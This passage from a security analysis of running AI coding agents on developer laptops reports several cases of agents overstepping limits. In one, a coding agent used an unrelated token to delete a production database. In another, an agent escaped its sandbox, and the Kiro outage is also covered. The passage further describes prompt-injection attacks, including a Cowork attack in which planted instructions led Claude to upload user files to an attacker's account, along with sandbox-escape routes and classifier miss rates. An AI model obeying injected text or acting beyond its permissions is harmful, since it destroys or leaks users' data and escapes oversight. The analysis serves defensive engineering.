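The measured figure is lower, although learning from failures should have raised it. Perhaps the attempts are not independent. A model may have a weakness in some attack scenarios and completely resist others, where repeated attempts achieve nothing. Suppose each attempt has a 1.25% chance of success in 8% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%, but 100 attempts succeed in only about 5.7% of scenarios.

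Rounding could explain the gap just as well. Anthropic gives only an approximate single-attempt rate, and a true rate of 0.06% would produce 5.8% after 100 independent attempts.

An attacker can also try many agents once each instead of trying one agent 100 times. Tenet warned that one false error report could go into thousands of projects at once. At a success rate of 0.1%, if 1,000 agents read the text, the attack would succeed about once on average.

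Newer models have done better still. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, in tests that Anthropic commissioned. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Without auto mode or other added safeguards, the average success rate was 0.09%. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic review and 19.03% with full access, though OpenAI released a new version of that review before Anthropic published the results.

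Even if all 720 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The attempts repeated 72 scenarios, so they give less information than 720 different ones would. Trajectory Labs also developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7, but a determined attacker would adapt them to the current model and its classifier.

These rates are far below Tenet's 85%, even though both sets of tests included Claude Code and Codex. The models, settings and attacks differed, so the results do not contradict each other. But they suggest that a low rate on one set of attacks may not hold for another, particularly when the hostile text closely resembles material the developer wants the agent to act on.

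Anthropic reports that auto mode catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they happen. Anthropic based this figure on only 52 real cases from its own staff, and the classifier missed about nine of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. A stricter first stage, used alone, would have missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones.

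The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes the contents of files and web pages because they might contain injected instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier would accept this as permission to overwrite the repository's history. Anyone who accepts Premise 2 makes the same kind of mistake by treating a general request as consent to every step that follows.

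The classifier did better in more recent tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of these attacks, its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it also missed fewer of the attacks that Anthropic never had access to. In the experiment with paid testers, it missed 11% of dangerous commands. But those commands and the synthetic attacks were probably easier to recognise than overeager actions, which resemble what the user asked for. The 17% miss rate is therefore still the most relevant figure here, although it comes from an earlier version of the classifier.

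Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Developers choose their own mode and may use each one for different work, so auto mode may not account for the whole difference. The percentages also don't apply to ordinary sessions, because the sample contained only flagged ones.

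Premise 2 is false if taken literally. A weaker version, that nearly every action expresses the developer's wishes, is plausible for a recent agent with automatic review. Whether that is good enough depends on how much damage an occasional unwanted action can do. Anthropic still advises developers to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The testers' attention faded quickly, so this advice will probably work only if developers are rarely asked to review changes.

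## What a sandbox on the laptop does and does not contain

Unlike human approval or automatic review, a sandbox does not depend on anyone recognising that a command is dangerous. The third premise depends on the sandbox separating the agent from the credentials on the laptop.

By default, the Claude Code and Codex sandboxes restrict what a command can change and where it can send data, but the command can still read almost every file on the laptop, including files that hold credentials. The safety of those credentials therefore depends on the network rules and on how much of the agent's work runs inside the sandbox.

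### Process rules, containers and virtual machines

Every program relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files and network connections. Sandboxes differ mainly in whether the agent's commands use the laptop's kernel or a separate one.

The lightest kind applies rules to an ordinary process, meaning a running program. When the model requests a command, roughly the following happens:

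1. The agent loop turns the developer's settings into a policy that lists which folders the command can read, which it can change, and whether it can use the network.
2. The loop starts the command under this policy. Any further programs that the command starts inherit the same limits.
3. When one of these programs tries to open a file or a connection, the kernel applies the policy and either allows the attempt or returns an error.

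macOS has a built-in mechanism for this, Seatbelt. On Linux, both Claude Code and Codex normally use a tool named bubblewrap. In *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, Vaughan (2026) shows how Codex uses it to build a restricted view of the disk for each command. Bubblewrap first makes the entire disk available as read-only, then adds the project folder (the "workspace") as a place where the command can write. Codex combines this with seccomp, a Linux feature that blocks selected requests to the kernel.

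Landlock, another Linux mechanism, attaches file rules to the process. Codex uses it as a fallback on computers where bubblewrap does not work. According to OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, these rules also leave the whole disk readable, and on a kernel too old for Landlock the command runs with less isolation instead of failing. OpenAI's *Permissions* says that Codex refuses some policies it cannot enforce on such systems, so the weakness may affect only simpler policies.

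A container goes further and gives a program its own set of files. The program has access to the container's folders instead of the laptop's, plus any folder that someone has deliberately shared, or "mounted". But it still runs on the host computer's kernel. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, which summarises advice from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, points out that containers, Seatbelt and bubblewrap all share the host's kernel. A flaw in that kernel could therefore let a hostile program escape from any of them.

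A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, run on the laptop by a program called a hypervisor. An attacker inside it would normally have to break through the hypervisor to reach the laptop. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a sandbox of this kind for coding agents on Macs. Prasakis considers small virtual machines stronger than containers but finds the comparison with Seatbelt harder, because programs under Seatbelt share the Mac's kernel, yet that kernel also enforces Seatbelt's policy. Containers and virtual machines also overlap on a Mac, because Docker or a similar product runs Linux containers inside a Linux virtual machine.

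Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, uses a virtual machine because most of its users cannot judge whether a command is dangerous, so asking them to approve each one would achieve little. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel and files, and the laptop shares only the folder the user selects and Claude's own settings folder with it. The user's saved credentials stay in the keychain, the laptop's protected password store. The virtual machine gets a limited token for each session, which Anthropic can revoke separately.

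Anthropic first ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, but any failure at start-up made Cowork unusable. It then moved the agent loop out to the laptop and kept only code execution inside. Anthropic judges that this had minimal impact on security. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some need to work with other programs on the laptop. Those servers now run like any other software the user has installed, so the virtual machine does not contain them.

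### What a sandboxed command can reach

Suppose an agent, deceived or overeager, runs a command that looks for credentials and tries to send them off the laptop. The table shows the usual result for each kind of sandbox with default settings.

| The command tries to use | Process rules (Claude Code, Codex) | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key file in the home folder | It can read the file | The file is absent unless someone has mounted its folder | The file is absent unless someone has mounted its folder |
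| An environment variable | It inherits the developer's variables, though Codex removes some | It gets only the variables set for the container | It gets only the variables set inside the machine |
| The socket of the SSH agent or Docker | The result depends on the operating system and installed filters | The socket is absent unless someone has mounted it | The laptop's socket is absent unless someone has forwarded it |
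| An outside address | Codex blocks it; Claude Code asks for approval | It can usually connect unless the container has a firewall | The result depends on the product; Cowork uses an allowlist |

Claude Code and Codex leave the disk readable partly because development tools need files from many places outside the project. Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access* confirms that Codex can read files across the computer but write only in the workspace. The limit on writing doesn't stop an attacker from copying a key, because copying doesn't change the original file.

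Developers can close this gap. In Claude Code, they can stop sandboxed commands from reading specific files, or anything in the home folder outside the project. Codex's permission profiles, which were still in beta in July 2026, can deny access to the entire disk except the system folders that common tools need. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files, so a developer who lists files one by one has to remember them all, including the AWS credentials file that Claude sent out in the February exercise.

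Many developers keep tokens in environment variables, which are named settings that a program passes on to the programs it starts. Claude Code passes these variables on unless the developer lists them for removal. By default, Codex passes on all variables except those with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names, according to *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026). Filtering by name catches GITHUB_TOKEN but misses DATABASE_URL, a common name for a database address that often includes the password. It can also break tools that need a removed token, and these tools then report only a failed login, which may tempt developers to switch the filter off. Even a perfect filter would leave the same tokens readable wherever the developer's tools have also saved them to disk.

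Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same computer, are easy to overlook. The SSH agent, which is not an AI agent, keeps unlocked keys in memory and uses them to sign logins for any program that can reach its socket. A program can therefore log in without reading the key. Docker's socket is more dangerous, because Docker runs outside the sandbox and starts whatever the program requests. Anthropic warns that access to it "effectively grants access to the host system".

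On macOS, Seatbelt blocks the SSH agent and Docker sockets by default. On Linux, Claude Code blocks them only if an optional seccomp filter is present, and the rest of the sandbox runs without it. If the sockets are reachable, an SSH login still needs a route to the server, which the network rules may deny, but a request to Docker doesn't have to leave the laptop. Codex's network filter has a list of permitted sockets, which is empty by default.

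Claude Code blocks a sandboxed command from reaching outside addresses directly and sends its traffic through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the requested address against an egress allowlist, which starts empty. The first time a command needs a new address, the developer or the auto mode classifier decides whether to allow it. In the mode that skips permission requests, Claude Code allows every address unless the developer has blocked it or made the allowlist strict.

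Codex turns the network off altogether, but developers have a reason to turn it back on. Course slides from UT Austin include a Codex configuration with network access on, and a comment explains that installing software fails without it. Restricting the connection to listed addresses requires a second setting, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that commands get unrestricted outbound access if the network is on and that setting is off. If a developer changes only the first setting, commands in the sandbox can read every key file and send it anywhere.

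When OpenAI uses Codex internally, it allows expected network destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Work that happens outside the sandbox

Codex applies its sandbox automatically in its default mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. In Claude Code, the sandbox was still off by default in October 2026. If a developer turns it on but a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the developer has configured it not to start in that case.

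Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. That figure measures convenience and is little evidence of how many attacks the sandbox stops. Fewer prompts might improve security by reducing approval fatigue, but Anthropic gives no figures on whether users examine the remaining prompts more carefully.

Even when it is on, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in tools that read files and fetch web pages run outside it, under separate permission rules, so blocking a key file in the sandbox settings doesn't stop the Read tool from opening it. Hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, and MCP servers also run outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access. MCP servers run outside Codex's sandbox too, and Codex's connectors and approved exceptions have their own controls.

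A blocked command can also run outside the sandbox on a second attempt. Claude can ask to retry it without the sandbox, and the developer or the classifier then decides. Anthropic acknowledges that the retry may be approved because an injected prompt is persuasive or the developer is tired. Any rule a developer has written to approve a command in advance also approves its retry outside the sandbox, so the developer may not have to click at all.

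The most serious gap for a cloud account comes from tools that don't work in the sandbox. On a Mac, programs written in Go may fail to verify encrypted connections there. Anthropic's examples include gcloud, which manages Google's cloud, and Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. The recommended fix is to run them outside the sandbox, where they have the developer's full access and stored credentials. Docker, most database clients and plain SSH also have to run outside it. As a result, commands that can delete a production database may run unsandboxed, even when a harmless test run is contained.

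When a program is excluded from the sandbox, a command that uses it to change something still normally needs a matching permission rule or approval from the developer or the classifier. This brings back the reliance on human and automated judgement that a sandbox is meant to reduce.

Anthropic says the sandbox for shell commands is not sufficient on its own for fully unattended work. Developers who want a more complete boundary can run all of Claude Code inside an isolated environment, which puts file tools, MCP servers and hooks under the same limits as shell commands. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists four ways to do this on the developer's own machine: a standalone version of the same process sandbox, a ready-made development container, a custom container, and a virtual machine. The developer still has to decide which credentials to put inside that environment. OpenAI warns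 that if Codex runs in a development container without its inner sandbox, a malicious project can send out anything available in the container, including Codex's login.

### How files and settings cross the boundary

Some failures don't require a flaw in the kernel or the hypervisor. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that ran code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloads someone else's project to review a proposed change, and the project includes a Claude Code settings file that contains a hook. Claude Code read those settings at startup, before it asked whether the developer trusted the folder, so the hook ran immediately.

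In the other two cases, the program also processed material from the folder before anyone had decided to trust it. Anthropic fixed this by not reading project settings until the user agrees. But the developer still has to decide whether to trust a folder they may have downloaded specifically to inspect.

An agent can also get around a sandbox through files it is allowed to write. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes weaknesses that the security company Pillar found in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote a file that a trusted program outside would later run, load or treat as safe. That program had the developer's full permissions, so the file's contents took effect outside the sandbox.

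The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* gives examples of such trusted programs, including an editor extension that looks up which copy of Python to use. Pillar has a commercial interest in finding weak sandboxes, but three vendors released fixes, which suggests that the problems were real. Google downgraded the two findings about its own tools.

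The usual defence is a list of protected files inside the workspace. Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from changing Claude Code's own settings, the settings folders of common editors, and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. Codex keeps the project's Git folder and two folders for its own configuration read-only. These lists should stop the most obvious attacks, but each new tool on the laptop may trust a file that isn't listed.

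Anthropic's standalone sandbox also has a gap on Linux. It builds its list of protected files only at startup, so it does not protect the corresponding files in a repository that the agent downloads or creates later in the session. On macOS, it checks each write as it is attempted, so it covers new repositories too.

No list can protect the project's own code, because changing that code is the agent's job. If the developer then runs the program or its tests in an ordinary terminal, the agent's code runs with the developer's credentials. OpenAI similarly warns about scripts and build steps that other tools or people may run later. Developers could run the tests inside the sandbox too, but most code eventually has to run outside it.

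A virtual machine doesn't remove this problem either if it shares a folder with the laptop. The folder can also contain a link to a file outside it, so the software has to follow the link before it checks whether access is allowed. If it checks the link's own location instead, it may open that outside file. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* that researchers had got Cowork to break out of its isolation and access files on a Mac. Anthropic had only partially mitigated the problem at that point.

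### Data that leaves through an approved address

In another case, Cowork's boundary worked exactly as designed and the user's files still got out. An outside researcher reported it to Anthropic. Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's own address, because the product can't function without calling the model there. The attack went as follows:

1. The user's workspace contained a malicious file with hidden instructions and an API key, a credential for Anthropic's services that belonged to the attacker.
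2. Claude read the file and followed the instructions.
3. It read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage service, using the attacker's key.
4. The proxy checked where the request was going, found Anthropic's address on the allowlist, and let it through.
5. The files arrived in the attacker's own Anthropic account.

The attack did not need the user's credentials. Anthropic had kept those out of the virtual machine, which is good practice, but the attacker had supplied a different credential. The virtual machine limited the loss to what the user had shared with it, so keys elsewhere on the laptop were safe. But a workspace can also contain secrets, since many software projects keep passwords in a configuration file next to the code.

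Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now thinks of each entry as a grant of capability. The service at a single address may offer many functions to many customers. If the proxy checks only the address, a sandboxed program can use all those functions in any account for which it has a credential. The entry that Cowork needed to run the model also permitted file uploads to any customer's account.

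The fix was a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that checks each request to Anthropic's address. It passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the sender's behalf. Anthropic could not easily do this check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as a request from any other customer's program.

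This repair depended on Anthropic controlling both ends of the connection, so developers will have trouble copying it for other services. An agent that downloads code from GitHub, for example, needs GitHub's address on the allowlist, but GitHub also accepts uploads of code and files. Anthropic warns that allowing such a broad address can create a path for stolen data. Cloud providers pose the same problem because their customers often share addresses. A rule that lets an agent reach the company's own storage may also let it reach storage that an attacker rents from the same provider.

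To distinguish these cases, the proxy would have to read the request and identify the account. Claude Code's standard proxy can't do this because it doesn't decrypt traffic and decides only by the address the program gives. A program can therefore also name a permitted address but reach a different service behind it. An experimental setting does decrypt traffic so that the proxy can insert credentials the agent never sees, but it doesn't filter the content.

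Even a perfect proxy for shell commands would leave other routes open. Claude Code's web fetch tool follows its own permission rules, not the sandbox's allowlist. A sandboxed command could read a key and print it, and the agent could then try to include it in a web request or pass it to an MCP server.

### The host boundary and the network boundary

SideKernel's design helps explain why a strong sandbox can still fail to protect a cloud account. Prasakis distinguishes two boundaries. The south boundary, between the sandbox and the laptop, protects the laptop from malware and file damage. The north boundary, between the sandbox and every other computer, keeps data inside the sandbox from leaking out and protects other people's systems from a hostile agent.

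Much of the engineering in these sandboxes concerns the south boundary. The choice between a process sandbox, a container and a virtual machine largely determines how hard it is to break into the laptop. Kernels and hypervisors have withstood attacks for many years, and Anthropic reports that they held up well across its products. In the upload case, the custom proxy on the north boundary failed.

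Designers do address the north boundary. Codex blocks the network by default, Claude Code starts with an empty allowlist, and SideKernel has controls on both sides, though Prasakis says it does not treat them equally. But while the south boundary can stay almost the same across projects, the north boundary needs openings that depend on the task. Each package registry, code host or cloud service an agent has to use weakens it a little.

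This is the boundary that matters most for the cloud account. A process sandbox that leaves the disk readable protects the laptop from changes, but only the north boundary keeps the credentials secret. A container or virtual machine with no credentials inside is much safer, because a leak through an approved address then exposes the project but not the cloud keys. That advantage shrinks once someone mounts the home folder or adds a cloud token so the agent can deploy its work.

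A capable agent may also attack the north boundary directly. Prasakis cites an incident in which an agent system at OpenAI used a chain of vulnerabilities to escape its sandbox and reach the internet. It then inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident involved a powerful system rather than an ordinary coding session on a laptop, but it suggests that network restrictions need the same scrutiny as the barrier around the host.

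Premise 3 is therefore false for Claude Code and Codex with their default settings, because sandboxed commands can read the credentials. It can be true if the whole agent runs inside the boundary, every useful credential stays outside, and no host program acts on what the agent writes before the developer checks it. A developer can build this setup on a laptop, but it takes more than turning on a sandbox.

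Of the 80 respondents to Prasakis's survey for SideKernel, 68 used coding agents, and fewer than 40% of those 68 ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal contacts, a start-up community and university forums, and treats the result as an informal signal. The share may well be higher or lower among developers in general.

### What monitoring software loses

Stronger isolation makes a laptop harder for security teams to monitor. When companies' security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked why their monitoring software could not detect activity inside it. The software detects only a single hypervisor process, because the virtual machine that contains Claude also keeps the software out. Elastic had found much the same with Docker on a Mac when it reconstructed the Safe theft.

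Commands in a process sandbox remain ordinary processes on the laptop, so monitoring software can normally still observe them, although the barrier around them is weaker than a virtual machine's. A company that moves its agents from Seatbelt into virtual machines may make an escape less likely but lose its best means of noticing one.

Logs from the agent can replace part of what is lost. Cowork lets administrators retrieve event records afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. Codex can export a record of each command's approval and result to the company's own systems, though this is off by default. Better software won't remove one limit of such logs. When an injected instruction leads an agent to send data through a permitted route, Anthropic notes, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

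## How far the credentials on one laptop reach

If a command gets past the sandbox with a working credential, only premise 4 remains, that the damage will be limited and traceable. How limited it is depends on what the credential can reach indirectly as well as directly. A token that can only change code may still provide a way into production, the systems that real customers use, if a code change triggers a process with more access.

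### Reach as a graph

A graph makes such chains easier to count. Draw a point for every credential and every system, and an arrow from A to B whenever control of A gives control of B. The laptop's reach is everything that someone can arrive at by starting from its credentials and following the arrows. If R₀ is the set of credentials on the laptop, each round adds whatever the arrows lead to next:

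Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {B : some A in Rₙ has an arrow to B}

The credentials on a laptop reach every system they can open, every system that can be opened with credentials found on those systems, and so on until no new systems turn up. Microsoft's clean source principle covers the same links in the opposite direction, from a valuable system back to whatever controls it.

The graph shows what is possible, but not how likely it is. It also treats each step as needing only one thing, which is not always true. Bybit, for example, required multiple approvals. The graph also leaves out any arrows that its maker didn't know about.

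### A worked example

The following laptop is an illustration. It holds four credentials:

- a model key, which opens the account with the model's provider
- a repository token with write access, which opens the code repository
- a development cloud profile, which opens a cloud account for experiments
- a staging cluster file, which opens the cluster where the team tests new releases

The laptop has no production credentials. But any change in the repository triggers the team's build system, which turns code into a running program. The build system can deploy to the staging cluster, and it also has a deployment role, a set of permissions for installing new versions in the production account. That account controls the production database and its backups.

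An agent with the repository token can change production without holding the deployment role. It pushes a change, the build system builds and deploys it, and the new version runs in production with access to the database. Locking the build system's instructions would not prevent this, because the change is in the deployed program.

The laptop's credentials give access to eight systems. Four can be reached directly, and the build system, the production account, the database and the backups can be reached through other systems. The next table shows the effect of removing one arrow at a time.

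| Arrow removed | Systems still reached | Production still reached? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Yes |
| Model key → provider account | 7 | Yes |
| Repository token → repository | 3 | No |
| Development profile → development account | 7 | Yes |
| Staging file → staging cluster | 8 | Yes |
| Repository → build system | 4 | No |
| Build system → staging cluster | 8 | Yes |
| Build system → production account | 5 | No |
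| Production account → database | 7 | Yes, except the database |
| Production account → backups | 7 | Yes, except the backups |

Removing the repository token most reduces the number of systems within reach, but then the agent cannot submit its work. Cutting the link between the repository and the build system also stops automatic builds for testing. Removing the build system's access to production is probably the best option in the table. It leaves five systems within reach, none of them in production, and the main drawback is that someone else has to start or approve each deployment.

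Deleting the staging credentials file alone doesn't cut off the laptop's access to the staging cluster, because the build system still provides a route to it. A team that removes credentials from its laptops one by one could delete a fair number of them without reducing what the laptops can reach.

Railway, which hosts other companies' software, shows the same pattern. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers can mark an environment as restricted. Ordinary team members then cannot view its settings, variables or logs, but they can still trigger a deployment to it by pushing code. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) describes a switch that turns off these automatic deployments.

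Attackers know they can move from build systems to the cloud. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* cites an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz of malware that spread in May 2026. The malware targeted the tokens build systems use to authenticate and credentials for the three largest cloud providers.

### What real machines hold

Some attacks on software packages have given direct evidence of which credentials developers keep on their machines, because the attackers published what they stole. In August 2025, attackers released malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The malware searched each computer for credentials and uploaded them to public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian (2025), which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, identified 1,346 of these repositories and found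 2,349 different secrets in 1,079 of them. About half of the secrets still worked. About 85% of the infected systems ran macOS, so most were probably people's own computers rather than build servers.

Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) reports over a thousand valid GitHub tokens from the same attack, but only dozens of valid cloud credentials. The laptop in the example, with a repository token and no production credential, may therefore be fairly typical. However, Nx has its own GitHub application, which explains part of the imbalance.

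The next day, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public. GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in 2,399 of them, including 11,168 that worked. A little over 1,100 working secrets had led to about ten times as many in one step, although the larger figure may include duplicates. Even a laptop token that can only read code can lead to more credentials this way, because people leave them in private repositories.

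Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), appeared in September. According to Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the worm used a stolen npm token to log in as the developer, found the other packages that the developer maintained, and published infected versions of them. With one token, the worm could thus reach the computers of strangers who installed those packages.

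A second version followed in November. GitGuardian (2026) found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 compromised machines, which appeared 294,842 times in total. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that at least 3,760 still worked, and that each of these appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting one file would usually leave about seven copies. GitGuardian also reports that 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets. That figure probably includes copies, since the 33,185 different secrets average fewer than five per machine.

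These numbers don't describe a typical laptop. GitGuardian classified 59% of the machines as build servers, and Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) attributes only 23% of infections to developers' machines. The counts may also be too low. Wiz found that the worm's code for collecting secrets from cloud accounts never worked, apparently because of a bug, and GitGuardian notes that the worm did not search the folders where agents keep their memory.

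GitGuardian reports an average of 150 secrets per laptop, with thousands on some machines. This is weak evidence because it comes from an early-access programme for a product that GitGuardian was launching, and GitGuardian gives no sample size. In the same announcement, GitGuardian says it found around 40% of the most serious secrets in AI tools' folders and in log files. If that is even roughly right, coding agents have created new places for credentials to collect.

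In August 2026, a successor to the Shai-Hulud worm reportedly compromised more than 800 packages in under 15 hours. GitGuardian (2026) found that it searched 469 locations for secrets, up from 189 in an earlier version. The new locations include configuration files for Codex, Cursor and other agents, which suggests that attackers have noticed these files can hold credentials.

All these figures count credentials, but reach also depends on what each one can access. A laptop with 150 credentials for test accounts may be less dangerous than one with a single powerful token.

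### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted its production database. No attacker was involved. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

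1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it came across a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request, and nine seconds later the volume was gone.
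5. The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared with it.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. But Crane and Railway both published the request the agent sent, and they agree on what it was.

Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine. Railway's interface handled the request as it would one from a command-line tool or a build system.

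Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane says every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab says Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but PocketOS's covered the whole account. He admits that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Railway's list of token types is more specific than Crane's complaint, but Abdelwahab mentions no ordinary token limited to one kind of operation, such as changing domains. A token for the staging environment would have kept the agent out of production, but one created to manage production domains might still have allowed the deletion.

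Crane wrote the statement while PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and customers were rebuilding their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered all the data. It keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and an old part of its interface had made the normal backups look unavailable. But nothing on the laptop or in the token had limited the loss. Railway has since changed its interface so that deleted volumes can be recovered for 48 hours.

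In the graph for this case, the token connects directly to the whole account, without going through a build system. PocketOS would still have missed that connection when drawing its own graph, because it believed the token could only change domains.

### The AWS outage

A disputed outage at AWS raises the same question about authority. The Decoder relayed a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage.

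Amazon rejects this account in a public statement. It blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers asked about it. It also denies that a second event affected AWS.

Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. If so, even the company that runs AWS misjudged an engineer's access. This explanation doesn't rule out a bad decision by the agent, but the role made the deletion possible regardless of who or what chose it. Amazon didn't say in its statement where the agent was running, so the case is evidence about the authority people give agents, not about laptops in particular.

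Amazon responded with several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. In the worked example, a similar check between the build system and production would protect the database while still letting the agent submit code.

### Whose name is in the log

A cloud provider's log normally records the credential used for each request, so if an agent uses the developer's credential, the entry shows the developer's name. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* warns that this makes it impossible to distinguish an agent's actions from a person's in the audit logs, and rates the risk as high.

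The clues that could have exposed the intruders at Safe are of little help here, because an agent on the developer's laptop has the same IP address and operating system as the developer and often uses the same tools. The agent's records may show whether the agent or the developer acted, if a copy exists somewhere other than the laptop.

Chains also make actions harder to trace. In the worked example, the production log would show the deployment role, the build system's log would show which change it had built, and the repository's log would show the developer who pushed that change. An investigator would have to connect all three to get back to the laptop, and still could not tell whether the developer or the agent wrote the code.

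When Shai-Hulud 2.0 found no GitHub credential on a machine, it used an earlier victim's credential to upload what it had stolen, so the data appeared under that victim's name. Wiz points out that a company would therefore need the entire collection of leaked data to find out whether its own secrets were in it.

AWS recommends giving each type of agent its own identity, with a recognisable name and only the permissions it needs, and blocking agents from taking on roles meant for people. It also recommends logging access to stored data where logs of administrative changes are not enough. With these measures, a log can show that an agent made a request, but not whose instructions it was following.

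### A 12-hour token and a nine-second deletion

Safe required its developers to log in again every 12 hours. For a person, that is roughly a working day. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and a 12-hour token lasts long enough for 4,800 such deletions in a row:

12 × 3,600 ÷ 9 = 4,800

A token that expires after 15 minutes would still leave time for 100 deletions. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, which is fast for a person but long enough for another 66 deletions.

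Expiry is more useful against thieves who collect credentials and use them later. More than half of the secrets from Shai-Hulud 2.0 that Wiz could verify were short-lived tokens. Only 25 of those still worked on 1 December, a week after news of the attack broke, whereas over 60% of the stolen npm tokens did. The Nx attackers waited until the next day to open the private repositories, by which time many 12-hour tokens would have expired. Credentials without an enforced expiry can last for years. Of the publicly leaked credentials that GitGuardian found to be working in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026.

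Railway's 48-hour recovery period suits fast mistakes better than a shorter-lived token does, because people can reverse a deletion after they notice it instead of having to react within seconds.

### Whether least privilege already solves this

A security engineer could object that none of this is new, since under the principle of least privilege, every person and program should have only the permissions their work requires. PocketOS kept an account-wide token for changing domains, and the Amazon engineer had an overly broad role. If both companies had followed the principle, the agents could have done much less.

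That is a fair reading of both cases, and narrower tokens would reduce the reach of most laptops. But companies usually apply the principle to one credential at a time, whereas reach depends on how the credentials and systems connect. In the worked example, each credential on the laptop is already narrow. The agent needs to write code and the build system needs to deploy it, so together these permissions let the agent change production.

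The principle, properly applied, seems to cover the whole chain, but someone then has to trace that chain to work out how far the credentials reach. The remedy may also be something other than a smaller permission. If another person has to approve each deployment, the agent can no longer change production alone, even though it can write the same code and the build system keeps the same role.

For an afternoon's task, an agent may need only two of the many permissions a developer needs over a year. If the agent uses the developer's credentials, it gets all of them, even if they were carefully matched to the developer's job.

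People also have to know what a permission allows. PocketOS misunderstood what its token could do, partly because Railway's process made the broadest choice the easiest. Amazon has far more expertise, but it was still surprised by what an engineer's role allowed.

Premise 4 can be true of a laptop if someone has traced where its credentials lead, put a check on every route into production, and given the agent its own identity. Otherwise nobody knows how limited the damage would be, and the logs will probably show the agent's actions as the developer's.

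## Conditions under which a local machine can serve as a bastion

Each of the four premises can fail on an ordinary laptop, but a developer can address each one. The table restates them as checkable conditions. "Host" means the laptop's own operating system and whatever runs directly on it.

| Premise | Condition | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The laptop is as trustworthy as what it controls | **Clean host:** the host does nothing risky itself | Nobody uses the host to browse the web, read outside email or run unfamiliar code |
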